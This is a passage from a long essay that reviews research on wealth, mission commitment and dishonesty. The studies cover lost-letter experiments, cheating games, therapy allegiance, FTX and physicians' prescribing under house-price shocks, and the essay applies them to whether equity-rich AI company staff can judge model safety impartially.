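Replacing the card with cash lowered the return rate by 20 percentage points among poor households and by 9 points among rich ones, though the smaller drop could be due to chance. This is roughly what wealth saturation predicts for choices. Return rates did not differ clearly between €5 and €20 envelopes in either group, which matches the weak effect of reward size in the lying experiments.

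Money worries explain part of the gap between rich and poor households. The share of envelopes that poor households returned fell by about 8 percentage points with each week after payday, while rich households showed no such decline. The overall gap was 43 points, compared with 31 points for envelopes that contained a bank card and arrived around payday, after adjusting for how far people had to walk or drive. Education, social status or other differences could account for the rest, and the experiment can't separate them.

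An earlier version of the study, *Are the rich more selfish than the poor, or do they just have more money?* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop, 2017), made a stronger claim. It used a mathematical model of financial pressure and the value of money to each group. In that model, the rich and the poor cared equally about Joost, and the poor returned fewer letters only because they had less money. The 2021 version claims only that wealthier people are not less helpful. If the earlier model is right, wealth relieves financial pressure without making people kinder.

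The researchers also sent some households a letter promising €20 for posting an enclosed envelope, supposedly for a study of postal services. Poor households posted 60% of these, more than the 48% they had returned when only Joost stood to gain. Rich households posted 69%, fewer than the 86% they had returned for Joost, so the €20 motivated them less than doing a stranger a favour. The test included only 90 households, and some of the rich ones may simply have had no interest in a postal survey, but it is direct evidence that small sums have less influence on people with a few million euros.

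### Whether rich people behave worse

The best-known research on the subject, *Higher Social Class Predicts Increased Unethical Behavior* (Piff and colleagues, 2012), reported the opposite, that people of higher social class were more likely to lie, cheat and break traffic laws. If that were generally true, becoming rich might make AI staff less trustworthy, which would weaken the argument that wealth protects them from bias. But the traffic result came from watching expensive and cheap cars in California, and it has another possible explanation. Andreoni and colleagues point out that rich drivers can pay a fine more easily, and that a car is a poor guide to its owner's wealth.

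Later researchers have mostly failed to reproduce the original findings. *Social Status and Unethical Behavior* describes two repeats of the field studies, with larger samples and methods fixed in advance. Neither found that people of higher status behaved worse.

*Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* (Batruch, Sommet and Autin, 2025) repeated another of the 2012 studies in a survey of 33,536 people. The 108 participants in the original study imagined negotiating with a job candidate and said whether they would hide something the candidate needed to know. This is fairly close to an evaluator's temptation to leave a worrying result out of a report. In the new survey, people of higher social class were slightly less willing to deceive the candidate in the United States, France and India, and there was no clear difference in Switzerland. The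 correlation was tiny in the United States and France, at about −0.03, and somewhat larger in India, at −0.12. The survey measured only what people said they would do.

Batruch and colleagues did confirm that people of higher social class felt more entitled to special treatment in three of the four countries. That fits the idea that rich people can still feel underpaid, even if it doesn't make them lie more.

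*Social Class and (Un)Ethical Behaviour* (Gsottbauer, Müller and colleagues, 2022) reports two German experiments with real money at stake and more than 11,000 participants in total. Neither experiment supported the claim that people of higher status are less ethical. The 2020 working paper, *Social class and (un)ethical behavior*, describes the first one in detail. Participants thought of a letter from A to K, watched a computer draw one, and then typed in the letter they had supposedly thought of. An exact match won €20, and each step away from it on a wheel of letters reduced the prize by €2. Honest players would average €10.

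The average claim was €11.11, so people took about a ninth of what they could have gained by lying. Participants with more than €2,000 a month after tax claimed €10.72, against €11.20 for the rest, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for age, education and other characteristics. Before the game, the researchers had made half the participants feel relatively rich by asking them to think about the poor, and the other half relatively poor by asking them to think about the rich. Feeling richer didn't make people lie more and, if anything, led them to claim slightly less.

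The "rich" group in this experiment was mostly middle-class. Of the 3,014 people who gave their income, only 30 took home €7,500 a month or more. The researchers paid only 300 of the roughly 5,000 participants, so adding €10 to a claim raised the expected payment by about 60 cents. The experiment is good evidence against the idea that higher status corrupts ordinary people, but it has little bearing on multimillionaires.

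Studies of other kinds of behaviour give a mixed picture that leans slightly in favour of the rich:

- In Australia, Leigh and Leigh (2018), in *The Misaddressed Letter Experiment*, found that households in richer neighbourhoods returned more wrongly addressed letters.
- Trautmann, van de Kuilen and Zeckhauser, in *Social Class and (Un)Ethical Behavior*, studied a large Dutch sample and called the relationship "a complex mosaic". Wealthier people admitted to more tax cheating and adultery, but also did more volunteering, and were no more likely to report lying or taking bribes.
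- Wu (2025), in *People from Higher Social Classes are Slightly More Prosocial*, summarises a meta-analysis of 471 studies with 2.34 million participants. People of higher class helped others slightly more, but only when somebody could observe them. Few studies had tested this difference.

The last finding, if it holds up, matters for safety evaluators. Publicly refusing to approve a dangerous model can earn a person admiration, which may appeal to someone who already has plenty of money. An evaluator who privately takes a second look at an inconvenient result gets no such reward. But the Dutch letters are a counterexample, because rich households returned far more of them than poor ones with no one watching.

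### From €20 to $10 million

On this evidence, rich people are about as honest as everyone else, and perhaps a little more so when the gain is small. The argument about AI staff depends on the stronger claim that people with tens of millions of dollars remain honest when they could lose a large part of it.

A €20 note was a very mild test for the rich Dutch households, because it was 0.0008% of their average wealth. The same percentage of the average Anthropic employee's $44 million is about $350, and for an employee near the median it is about $80. Most employees would presumably report a safety problem even if it cost them $350. A $10 million loss would be 23% of the average employee's holding. The envelope would have had to contain about €6,200 to tempt a poor Dutch household with the same share of its wealth.

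That comparison assumes γ = 1, where only percentages matter. At γ = 2, losing $10 million lowers the employee's utility only about as much as gaining a €5 note raises that of a poor household with €27,000. (This treats a euro as a dollar and ignores future wages.) But such pocket change still mattered to poor families, who returned 20 percentage points fewer envelopes when they could keep the cash.

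A household also decides alone whether to keep a letter, but few AI employees could stop a release by themselves, so they are less tempted to stay silent than this calculation suggests.

The households and AI staff also differ in how they got their money. Some people may be rich partly because they are careful and reliable, traits that also lead people to return letters. Many AI staff became rich within two or three years because one company's shares rose. Comparing established rich and poor households cannot show how sudden wealth changes a person, especially when most of that wealth is still in the company whose models the person has to judge.

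## Studies of people who work for a cause

The second premise of the argument is that AI staff took their jobs to serve a mission. Such a commitment could protect their judgement because it makes money matter less to them, or because missions attract more honest people. Studies of pay and job choice partly support both ideas. But experiments on cheating and the record of psychotherapy research suggest that belief in a cause can distort judgement.

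### Accepting less pay

Some people give up money for work they value. Postdoctoral biologists often receive several job offers at once. Among offers to the same person, jobs that offered more freedom to do science paid less, even among employers outside universities. The pattern appears only when offers to the same person are compared, probably because the most able scientists get both more freedom and more money than their peers.

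Biologists may enjoy research without being motivated to do good. *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) tested the motive to do good more directly. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, 434 workers stated the lowest payment they would accept for a one-minute task. Those who had first read about the employer's gifts to charity asked for 14.0 cents on average, compared with 15.8 cents for the rest, a difference significant only at the 10% level. The message had the largest effect on workers with perfect ratings. Without it, they asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, and the message removed most of that premium.

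In a second experiment, 79 freelancers bid for a data-entry job at a real start-up. Those who had read that the company wanted to help its community and the environment bid $73 on average, while the rest bid $131. A few very high bids in the second group exaggerated the gap, and leaving out the most extreme bids cut the estimated effect to about $30.

These workers may not have been making a sacrifice. In the first experiment, those who took the charity programme as a sign that the employer treated workers well asked for less pay, while those who said the programme made them feel good did not clearly do so. Burbano points out that a purely selfish person also prefers a fair employer.

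Pay is an even weaker guide to the motives of AI staff, because most have never had to choose between the mission and a good income. Some have refused much larger offers from rivals, which is better evidence. But a refusal shows only what a person wants, and someone who would work for half the money can still misread a test result.

### Who chooses public service

A mission could also protect judgement by attracting honest people. Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019) found in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* that students who were more honest tended to prefer working for the government. The 862 students were studying law, economics or political science in Copenhagen, and many could expect to choose between a ministry and a better-paid job at a bank or law firm.

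Each student played 40 rounds of a mind game, reporting their guess at a die roll only after seeing the result. A match won 2 kroner, about 33 cents. An honest player would match about 6.7 times in 40, so the researchers could estimate how often each student cheated from the number of matches, Y:

estimated cheat rate = (6/5) × (Y/40 − 1/6)

A student who reported 20 matches would have an estimated cheat rate of 40%. Students who ranked public administration among their top two choices out of eight types of job cheated 36% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Students who gave more to charity in a separate task cheated less, and those who considered pay especially important cheated more. These two traits accounted for about 30% of the gap between the two groups.

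Barfort and colleagues also asked the students which sector they would choose at nine pay gaps, and found that higher government pay would attract more of the dishonest ones. Modest salaries seem to be one reason these students avoid government jobs.

In India the pattern is reversed. Hanna and Wang (2017) found in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* that students who cheated on a similar task were more likely to want government jobs, and that more generous students were less likely to. Among government employees, cheating on the task predicted corrupt behaviour at work, so these games do measure something that matters outside the laboratory. A job's official purpose is evidently a poor guide to who will apply for it, since that also depends on what else the job offers, including chances to make money.

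Frontier AI companies probably resembled the Danish civil service more closely in their early years than they do now. Someone who joined Anthropic when its shares were hard to value had less reason to join for the money than someone who joined in 2026. If the Danish result also applies to these companies, the early staff should be more honest on average than those who joined later. They also own most of the employees' shares, so they face the largest conflict of interest.

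However, the Danish gap was moderate, and even the students who preferred public administration cheated more than a third of the time. The game also measured only deliberate lying for personal gain. It didn't test how these students would behave if a lie also helped someone else.

### Cheating when someone else gains

In *Cheating more when the spoils are split*, Wiltermuth (2011) tested this with word puzzles. Participants tried to unscramble nine words and reported which ones they had solved, without having to write down the answers. They earned money for each word they reported solving, up to the first one they missed. The third word was "taguan", a flying squirrel, which none of 30 people had unscrambled in an earlier trial. Anyone who claimed to have solved it was almost certainly lying, and the lie let them collect money for the easier words that followed.

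| Payment for each word | Share who claimed "taguan" |
|---|---|
| $1 to the participant and $1 to a friend | 43% |
| $1 to the participant and $1 to a stranger | 37% |
| $1 to the participant | 27% |
| $2 to the participant | 22% |
| $2 to a stranger | 16% |

People who shared the gain with a friend cheated about twice as often as people who could keep the full $2. Generosity alone can't explain this, because participants said they would rather have an extra dollar themselves than give it to a friend, and they cheated least when a stranger got everything.

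Wiltermuth concludes that people cheat most when they have both a selfish motive and an excuse. Someone who cheats only for personal gain has to see it as greed, which most people dislike seeing in themselves. If another person gains too, the cheater can think of the cheating partly as a favour. Participants rated cheating as slightly less unethical when it also helped someone else, at 5.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 6.1.

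The groups were small, with 30 to 67 people each. The difference between sharing with a stranger and keeping $2 was barely statistically significant, and the difference between sharing with a stranger and keeping $1 could easily be due to chance. The effect of a friend's gain came almost entirely from women, which nobody had predicted.

Later experiments with other tasks support the same conclusion. In the main game in *The collaborative roots of corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015), one player privately rolled a die and reported the number to a partner, who then did the same. If the two reports matched, each player received that number of euros. Otherwise, neither got anything. Honest pairs would match one time in six, but the actual pairs matched several times as often. They matched 48% more often than people who made both rolls alone, and 96% more often than pairs in which lies benefited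 only the other player. This is consistent with an explanation that combines motive and excuse.

A repeat of the main game found a similar but smaller effect. The first meta-analysis of such games, *Collaborative Dishonesty* (2021) by Leib, Köbis and colleagues, covers 87,771 decisions by 10,923 people. Larger rewards made people more dishonest in these shared games, but not in most die-rolling tasks that people did alone.

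AI staff are in a similar position to these pairs, because they all own shares in the same company. An evaluator who plays down a worrying result protects their own $10 million in shares and the shares of thousands of colleagues, some of them friends, so the evaluator may feel loyal rather than greedy.

Giving to charity can also serve as an excuse for dishonesty. In *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* (2026), Mokos, Fedor and colleagues had 144 people, mostly Hungarian students, play 20 rounds of the paired game as the second player. The first player was secretly a computer, which either reported fair rolls or favoured high numbers as a dishonest partner would. For half the participants, a win also sent a donation of less than €1 to a charity they had chosen, such as a dog shelter.

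An honest player would average 3.3 matches. Without the donation, the typical participant reported 3, whether the partner seemed honest or not. With it, the typical participant reported 4 with an honest partner and 5 with a dishonest one. The donation made a clear difference only with the dishonest partner. The prizes were a few euros at most, so a donation worth less than €1 was enough of an excuse to tempt some people who otherwise hardly cheated.

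Donations don't always have this effect. Mokos and colleagues describe one earlier experiment in which people seemed to lie more for a cancer charity than others had lied for themselves, but the two groups were in separate studies. In another experiment, people lied less when the money went to an anonymous participant. Research on dishonesty has also had retractions and allegations of fraud, so agreement between separate laboratories is stronger evidence than any single percentage.

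Anthropic's cofounders and other staff who plan to donate their shares have an even better excuse than the Hungarian students. Wealth also does little to weaken their motive, because money they plan to give away is worth nearly as much to them when they are already rich.

A lie about a word puzzle in a laboratory costs only the researcher money, but a wrong judgement about an AI model could hurt many people. Leib writes in *Scientific American* that groups are more honest when they believe their lies harm others. A committed evaluator should therefore be hard to tempt unless it is unclear whether the model is dangerous.

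### When researchers believe in a treatment

People who cheat in these experiments know that they are lying. Psychotherapy research offers evidence about bias in people who are trying to find the truth. Many trials compare two kinds of therapy, and the researchers often invented one of them, trained in it or defended it in print. Their preference for that therapy is called researcher allegiance.

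In 1999 Lester Luborsky and colleagues studied 29 comparisons between therapies. They rated each research team's allegiance to a therapy from the team's own statements, its colleagues' opinions and the wording of its papers. The correlation between a team's allegiance and how much better its favoured therapy did was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Later estimates are much lower. Thomas Munder and colleagues combined 30 meta-analyses in 2013 and found an average correlation of 0.26. By this estimate allegiance accounts for about 7% of the variation in results, compared with about 72% by the 1999 estimate.

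The correlation does not prove bias, as Yan Leykin and Robert DeRubeis argued in 2009. Researchers may favour a therapy because earlier trials showed that it works, in which case the therapy's effectiveness would explain both their allegiance and their results. Munder and colleagues tested this explanation in 2012 by comparing only therapies for post-traumatic stress that appear to work about equally well. Across 29 comparisons, allegiance still explained 12% of the variation in results. This doesn't rule out Leykin and DeRubeis's explanation if the therapies differ in ways that earlier trials missed.

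Allegiance can affect a trial's results without anyone falsifying data. A team may give its favoured therapy to experienced therapists and the rival one to people with a few days' training. It may choose a questionnaire that suits its own method, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Some of the favoured therapy's advantage could be real, since therapists who believe in a treatment may deliver it better, but the results would still mislead a clinic whose staff did not share that belief.

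Researchers who study allegiance bias may have it themselves. In the 2013 overview, the correlation was higher in meta-analyses whose authors already believed in allegiance bias.

Safety evaluators make many choices of this kind, such as how long to spend trying to get dangerous behaviour out of a model, which version to test, and whether a strange result deserves another week of work. An evaluator convinced that their company is the careful one may stop looking sooner, and would probably be just as convinced without any shares. Therapy researchers do have financial interests, though, because a successful therapy brings grants, book sales and training fees. Their record therefore shows that findings can follow convictions when far less than $10 million is involved, but not how much of the effect would remain with no money at all.

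### The collapse of FTX

Critics who doubt that good intentions protect judgement often mention FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, described finance as a way to earn money for good causes and promised to give nearly all of it away. FTX collapsed in November 2022 with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing. Much of it had gone to Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024.

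Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk was extreme. In an interview in March 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen described a bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying the only one. Bankman-Fried was willing, with some caveats, to take the bet and keep repeating it. After ten rounds, the expected number of Earths would have risen by about 22%, but the chance that any were left would be about 1 in 840.

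This attitude follows from valuing every extra unit of good equally, which means having a relative risk aversion of zero. Ordinary people saving for themselves would refuse the bet, because they have far more to lose than to gain. A donor who values money only for the good works it funds has less reason to be cautious, and may accept risks on behalf of other people that those people would reject.

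Wiltermuth's first study involved a fraud with a similar excuse. The 124 participants imagined running a Ponzi scheme, in which money from new investors pays earlier ones. Of those who would keep all the new money, 18% said they would take on more investors, compared with 34% of those who would share some of it with the earlier investors.

FTX is only one case. It shows that a declared mission does not reliably prevent fraud, but plenty of people commit fraud without a mission, and many donors earn large fortunes honestly. A fair test would compare the rate of fraud among founders who promise to give their money away with the rate among similar founders who don't. It's also unclear how sincere Bankman-Fried was, because he dismissed much of this ethical talk as a game in messages to a journalist after the collapse. Customers had no way to tell whether his commitment was sincere. If it was,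 it failed to prevent the fraud, and if it was partly for show, it helped to win the trust of people who took it as a sign of good character.

### When the company's success becomes the mission

How commitment affects an evaluator depends on what they think the mission requires. Suppose they believe it requires safe AI, whoever builds it, and tests show that their company's newest model could help someone make a biological weapon. Delaying the release would serve the mission but hurt the share price. Commitment protects the evaluator's judgement in this case, because it gives them a strong reason to object and accept the loss, and makes it hard for them to describe staying silent as a good deed.

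Staff may instead think the mission depends on their company staying ahead. Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers focused on safety to be at the frontier than to leave it to others. By that reasoning, a long delay can damage the mission as well as the share price. OpenAI, by contrast, promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing and start helping if a careful rival came close to building human-level AI first.

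It may be right to release a risky model to keep a careless rival from taking the lead. Suppose an evaluator thinks that release carries a 2% chance of serious harm, and that delay would let the rival take the lead, with a 3% chance of equally serious harm. Someone who cared only about the mission would choose release, but would choose delay if the second figure were 1%. Nobody can measure the difference between 1% and 3% in a case like this, and both the evaluator's shares and their loyalty to the company make the higher figure more attractive. Because they have a good reason to take the risk from rivals seriously, they may never suspect that anything else influenced their estimate.

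Commitment can add to the bias here, because it gives people another reason to want to believe the higher figure and a respectable justification for believing it. Adam Scholl's proposal to pay evaluators in cash would remove much of the financial pressure on the estimate, but evaluators paid this way could still be just as loyal to the company's strategy.

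## Physicians and financial advisers when their fees or wealth change

Physicians swear to put their patients first, and many of them are rich. They are therefore more like AI staff than people suggest when they argue that AI staff can be trusted because they need money less than doctors do and are more devoted to a cause. Physicians' fees and wealth also sometimes change for reasons unrelated to their patients, so economists can check whether the patients then get different treatment.

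### How rich physicians are

Medscape, a website for doctors, surveyed 5,916 people for its 2026 report on physicians' wealth and debt, according to *Orthopedic surgeons among the wealthiest specialties* in Becker's Spine. Becker's ASC reported that 19% had a net worth of $5 million or more, up from 11% in 2023. The median net worth was between $1 million and $2 million, and 24% had less than $500,000.

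Tax records measure income more reliably. Using them, Gottlieb, Polyakova and colleagues (2025) found in *The Earnings and Labor Supply of U.S. Physicians* that the average physician earned $350,000 in 2017 and that 24% of physicians were in the top 1% of the national income distribution.

The typical Anthropic employee, with about $10 million in shares, is several times as rich on paper as the typical doctor. But the newest AI staff, with perhaps $1 million to $2 million in shares, are close to the middle of Medscape's range for doctors. Unlike most AI staff, most doctors also have wealth that isn't tied to their work. On average, 38% of doctors' wealth is in retirement accounts, 27% is in homes and other property, and about 2% is in business holdings.

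Many doctors also have large debts. Becker's ASC reported that, in the same survey, 59% were paying off a mortgage on their main home and 21% owed $500,000 or more on mortgages. Chetty studied commitments like these, so moderate losses may hurt doctors more than you would expect from their incomes.

### Income and substitution effects

A higher fee affects how much a doctor works in two ways. If Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, starts to pay more for cataract surgery, the doctor has a reason to do more operations because each one now earns more compared with an afternoon off. Economists call this the substitution effect. But the higher fee also makes the doctor richer, so extra money matters less to them and they may do fewer operations. This is the income effect, and it is stronger when γ is high.

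Chetty's reasoning about wages applies here too, except that one fee usually provides only part of a doctor's income. If a 1% higher fee raises total income by s percent, the reward for one more operation changes by roughly

1 − γ × s percent

If Medicare provides only a quarter of a doctor's income, a fee rise lowers the reward only if γ is above 4. A doctor who does more work after a fee rise could still have a fairly high γ, so fee changes are a weak test of wealth saturation.

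A fall in the value of the doctor's house is a better test. It makes the doctor poorer but leaves the fee unchanged, so only the income effect remains. A doctor who was rich enough not to care about money would treat patients as before.

### When Medicare changes its fees

Clemens and Gottlieb (2014), in *Do Physicians’ Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?*, studied Medicare's 1997 merger of 210 payment regions into 89. Medicare adjusts its fees for local costs, so the new boundaries raised fees in some areas, mostly rural, and lowered them in others, mostly urban.

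Clemens and Gottlieb found that a 2% rise in fees led to about 3% more care. The increase built up over several years and came mainly from more intensive services rather than more services. Earlier researchers had found the opposite. After a similar change in Colorado, for example, doctors provided more care when their fees fell, as a strong income effect would predict. Government forecasters assumed that doctors nationally would offset 30% to 50% of any fee cut with extra work. Clemens and Gottlieb suggest that higher fees can also lead doctors to invest in equipment and new ways of working, which would explain why their result was different.

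Doctors responded most to fee changes where they had most discretion. Cataract operations and colonoscopies increased strongly, while cancer procedures and dialysis hardly changed. Clemens and Gottlieb explain this with a model in which doctors care about both their income and their patients' health. In the model, money has little influence on who gets a treatment that would clearly help some patients and harm others, but more influence when the benefit is moderate or uncertain. An AI evaluator with mixed test results is in a similar position to a doctor deciding on a cataract operation.

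A higher fee may pay for useful treatment that used to lose money, so more care isn't necessarily worse. Among patients with heart disease, Clemens and Gottlieb found no clear effect of higher fees on deaths, heart attacks or hospital stays, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a benefit.

Gottlieb and colleagues found a smaller response in the short run. When Medicare raised its fee for a procedure by 1%, doctors performed about 0.4% more of them. Doctors past their peak earning years also put off retirement when their earnings rose, although extra money should make it easier to stop working. Younger doctors took pay into account when choosing a specialty. Gottlieb and colleagues estimate that the share of internists with top exam scores would nearly double if Medicare paid for internal medicine as generously as for dermatology.

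These results concern doctors' choices, and they show that pay still matters to people who earn $350,000 a year and have promised to serve others. An older study, *Reference Incomes, Loss Aversion, and Physician Behavior* (Rizzo and Zeckhauser, 2003), found a limit to this. Young male physicians who earned less than their reference income, the level against which each man judged his own earnings, went on to raise their incomes considerably. The reference income had no such effect on those who already earned that much or more.

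That gives the saturation argument some support, because it suggests people can reach a point where they stop chasing money. But that point depends on what they compare themselves with, as in prospect theory.

### Richer and poorer specialties

If wealth protects doctors' judgement, the richest specialists should respond least to money. In Medscape's survey, reported in Becker's ASC's *The physician specialties most (and least) likely to be worth $5M+*, 39% of radiologists and orthopaedic surgeons had more than $5 million, compared with 9% of rheumatologists.

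Doctors who buy their own MRI scanners can bill for the scans they order. In *Acquisition of MRI equipment by doctors drives up imaging use and spending* (2010), Laurence Baker found that orthopaedists' patients had about 38% more scans within 30 days of a first visit once the orthopaedists began billing for them. Among neurologists, who usually earn less, the increase was nearly 20%, the trade site HealthExec reported. Before the purchases, scanning had been growing at similar rates among doctors who later bought scanners and those who did not.

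In that study, the richer specialty responded more. A later study by Shreibati and Baker, of patients with lower back pain, suggests the opposite. After each group acquired scanners, scanning rose more among primary care doctors than among orthopaedists, according to Health Imaging's *Study*. Primary care doctors are near the bottom of Medscape's wealth ranking, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists No. 1 among physician specialists with $5M or more*. But they may have ordered few scans to begin with, in which case the same number of extra scans would be a larger percentage increase.

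Convenience may explain some of the extra scans, but a comparison described in Scientific American's *Patients get more unnecessary scans from doctors who own equipment* suggests it doesn't explain all of them. The comparison covered 500 lower-back scans ordered by orthopaedic surgeons. When the surgeon had a financial interest in the scanner, 106 of 250 scans found nothing seriously wrong, compared with 57 of 250 when the surgeon had none. The problems that the other scans found were about equally serious in both groups. The surgeons with a financial interest were apparently scanning more people who didn't need it.

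Not every study found an effect. Ohsfeldt, Li and Schneider (2015), in *In-office magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) equipment ownership and MRI volume*, compared MRI volume at 23 orthopaedic practices that acquired a scanner and 23 similar practices that did not. They compared the year before the purchase with the year after, leaving out the year of purchase because a practice may then work through a backlog of patients. The difference between the two groups was small and could easily have been due to chance. However, the sample was also small, and the researchers relied on a survey supported by the orthopaedic surgeons' professional academy.

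The differences in prescribing associated with industry payments don't closely track doctors' wealth either. *Physician Payments from Industry Are Associated with Greater Medicare Part D Prescribing* (Perlis and Perlis, 2016) compared doctors who received the most money from drug and device companies with doctors in the same specialty who received none. The extra prescribing cost per patient ranged from $27 in general surgery to $2,931 in neurology. Some neurologists treat diseases that need very expensive drugs, so this gap doesn't necessarily mean that neurologists are that much easier to influence.

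Well-paid specialties also differ in how much industry money they accept. In *Unsolicited Patient Complaints and Industry Payments for US Physicians* (2025), surgical subspecialists were more likely than internists to receive large payments, while radiologists and anaesthesiologists were less likely. A plausible reason is that companies pay the doctors who decide which products to buy or prescribe.

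### When the doctor's house loses value

Comparisons between specialties don't separate the effect of wealth from other differences between, for example, surgeons and family doctors. In *How Do Financial Conditions Affect Professional Conduct?*, Erel, Ge and Ma (2025) avoided much of this problem by following the same people as their wealth changed. They studied 92,937 American healthcare providers from 2010 to 2020. Most were physicians, and about a tenth were nurse practitioners, nurses with advanced training who can prescribe addictive drugs in most states.

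Erel and colleagues used property records to find where each provider lived, then tracked house prices in that postal area. They compared those prices with the provider's Medicare prescriptions for opioids, a class of addictive painkillers. Prescribing opioids can increase a doctor's income, because patients who depend on them tend to return and most American doctors are paid partly by how many patients they see. The researchers left out hospital staff, who gain less from repeat visits.

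Their main calculation has this form:

log(opioid prescriptions) = β × (house price growth the year before) + provider effect + office area and year effect

The provider effect removes lasting differences between people, such as one doctor always being quicker to prescribe opioids than another. The last term removes anything that affected everyone working in the same city that year. The remaining variation shows whether a provider prescribes more than usual after house prices have done badly where they live.

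The estimate of β was −0.54, so when house prices grew one percentage point more slowly, providers prescribed about 0.54% more opioids. House price growth typically varied by about 6 points, and growth that much slower went with 3% more opioids. Prescriptions for other drugs also rose, but by less, so opioids made up a larger share of the total.

The 2007–2009 financial crisis caused much larger losses. House prices fell by 27% on average in the worst-hit half of areas. Providers who lived there prescribed about 16% more opioids in 2010–2012 than providers elsewhere, after allowing for lasting differences between them. The gap faded after 2012, perhaps because house prices recovered. The prescription records begin in 2010, so the researchers could not observe the gap opening.

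Losses seemed to matter more than missed gains, as loss aversion predicts. A one-point fall in prices went with 0.77% more opioids, while a one-point reduction in growth that was still positive went with 0.41% more. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

Providers stood to gain very little money. After house price growth slowed by about 4 percentage points, the charges they submitted to Medicare rose by 0.3%. If pay rose by the same percentage, a doctor earning $350,000 would gain about $1,000 a year. That would recover only a small part of the loss on an expensive house, and most of the gain may not have come from opioids. Small incentives may be enough to shift a decision that a doctor makes many times a week and can defend either way.

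### Whether the patients explain it

One objection to the opioid result is that patients also lose money when house prices fall in their town, and some may ask for more painkillers because they are stressed or ill. A doctor could then prescribe more without being influenced by the value of their own house.

Erel and colleagues tested whether patients' troubles explained the extra prescribing by comparing providers who worked in the same office in the same year but lived in different places. Two such doctors treat people from the area around the practice, even if prices have fallen where one lives and risen where the other lives. If patients' troubles were the explanation, the two should prescribe similarly. Instead, the provider from the area with weaker prices prescribed more, and β was −0.47, close to the original estimate.

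Doctors in one practice might still attract their own neighbours as patients, so the researchers repeated the main calculation using only those who lived unusually far from work, 20 kilometres away on average. The estimate was again almost the same, at −0.53. Differences between colleagues' patients could still explain the result if they tracked the colleagues' house prices even among doctors living far from work, but this seems unlikely.

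Providers also prescribed about 5% more attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder drugs, which some people misuse, when house prices grew 4 percentage points more slowly. Providers whose house prices did badly were also slightly more likely to accept opioid-related payments from drug companies, including lunches with sales representatives. This suggests that doctors under financial pressure become more open to industry influence.

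### Nurse practitioners, physicians and state rules

Nurse practitioners earn less than physicians, so a house is probably a larger share of their wealth. When house prices grew 6 percentage points more slowly, nurse practitioners prescribed 12% more opioids, while other providers prescribed 1.8% more. Nurse practitioners were only a tenth of the sample, but by these figures they account for about two-fifths of the average effect.

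The difference was even larger after price falls of about 4% or more. Nurse practitioners then prescribed 36% more opioids, while the others prescribed about 1% more. That 1% change can't be distinguished from zero, since its margin of error runs from roughly a 2% decrease to a 4% increase.

This is some of the best evidence that wealth reduces the influence of money on professional decisions, but it compares two professions that differ in training, patients and working conditions. Many states also gave nurse practitioners more freedom to prescribe in recent years, and some of them may have been building up a practice when house prices fell. The other providers, mostly physicians, also showed a small but statistically significant increase of 1.8%.

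The strength of the response also depended on state rules. States introduced databases of patients' past prescriptions, limits on doses, and laws against clinics that sold opioids to almost anyone. House prices affected prescribing before a state adopted its first such measure, but had no detectable effect afterwards. Erel and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. House prices were also recovering in much of the country during these years, and the recovery would have weakened the effect if losses matter more than missed gains.

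If the rules did cause the change, they worked without making doctors richer or removing their financial interest in repeat visits. They limited what a doctor could do and made excessive prescribing easier to spot. For an AI company, a similar rule might set in advance which test results block a release, so that evaluators have less room to interpret them afterward.

### Financial advisers and obstetricians

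Dimmock, Gerken and van Alfen found in *Real Estate Shocks and Financial Advisor Misconduct* (2021) that financial advisers committed more misconduct when their homes earned poor returns. They compared advisers who worked at the same firm and lived in the same postal area. Customers' own losses probably don't explain this pattern, because it also held for misconduct against customers in other states.

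The effect was stronger among advisers who had more trouble borrowing, which suggests that a shortage of cash was part of the reason. It was also stronger among advisers whose careers would suffer less from misconduct. The misconduct therefore looks deliberate, since someone who weighs the chance of punishment probably knows they are doing something wrong. An evaluator who gives a risky model the benefit of the doubt faces almost no such punishment, because nobody can easily prove that the judgement was dishonest.

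Erel and colleagues point out that Dimmock and colleagues could not tell whether advisers became less honest or worked more, which would give them more opportunities to break the rules. The shift towards opioids within doctors' prescriptions is stronger evidence of a change in judgement.

Erel and colleagues report that health economist Yanhao Wang (2025) linked lower returns on physicians' homes to more caesarean sections, which usually pay more than vaginal births. Wang's dissertation also found worse patient outcomes when physicians' wealth shrank, according to Indiana University's Kelley School of Business, where Wang studied.

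Another study of childbirth helps to separate doctors' choices from their beliefs. Johnson and Rehavi's *Physicians Treating Physicians* compared mothers who were doctors with similar mothers who were not. The doctors were about 10% less likely to have a caesarean, and their choice of obstetrician or hospital explained only a quarter of the gap. Financial incentives affected how obstetricians treated other mothers, but had little effect on how they treated fellow doctors.

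If money had convinced obstetricians that more women needed caesareans, they would presumably have recommended more of them to their colleagues too. The result therefore suggests that money changed their choices more than their beliefs. It isn't conclusive, because a mother with medical training can also challenge a sincere but mistaken recommendation. Either way, the bias had less effect when the patient understood the evidence. A safety evaluator's report may likewise need a reader who has the expertise to question it and owns no shares in the company.

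The opioid study can't separate the two explanations, because both would lead to the same prescription. A doctor with money worries might knowingly give patients what they ask for, or might find their descriptions of pain more convincing than before.

### Financial strain and great fortunes

The house-price studies support part of the saturation argument. Professionals who become poorer respond more to money, and those who were already better off seem to respond less. But changes in house prices affect a person's wealth while leaving the reward for a bad decision about the same. A doctor whose house doubles in value earns no more from an extra prescription. When AI staff's shares rise, they have more at stake as well as more wealth, so wealth might not protect them from bias even if housing wealth strongly protects doctors.

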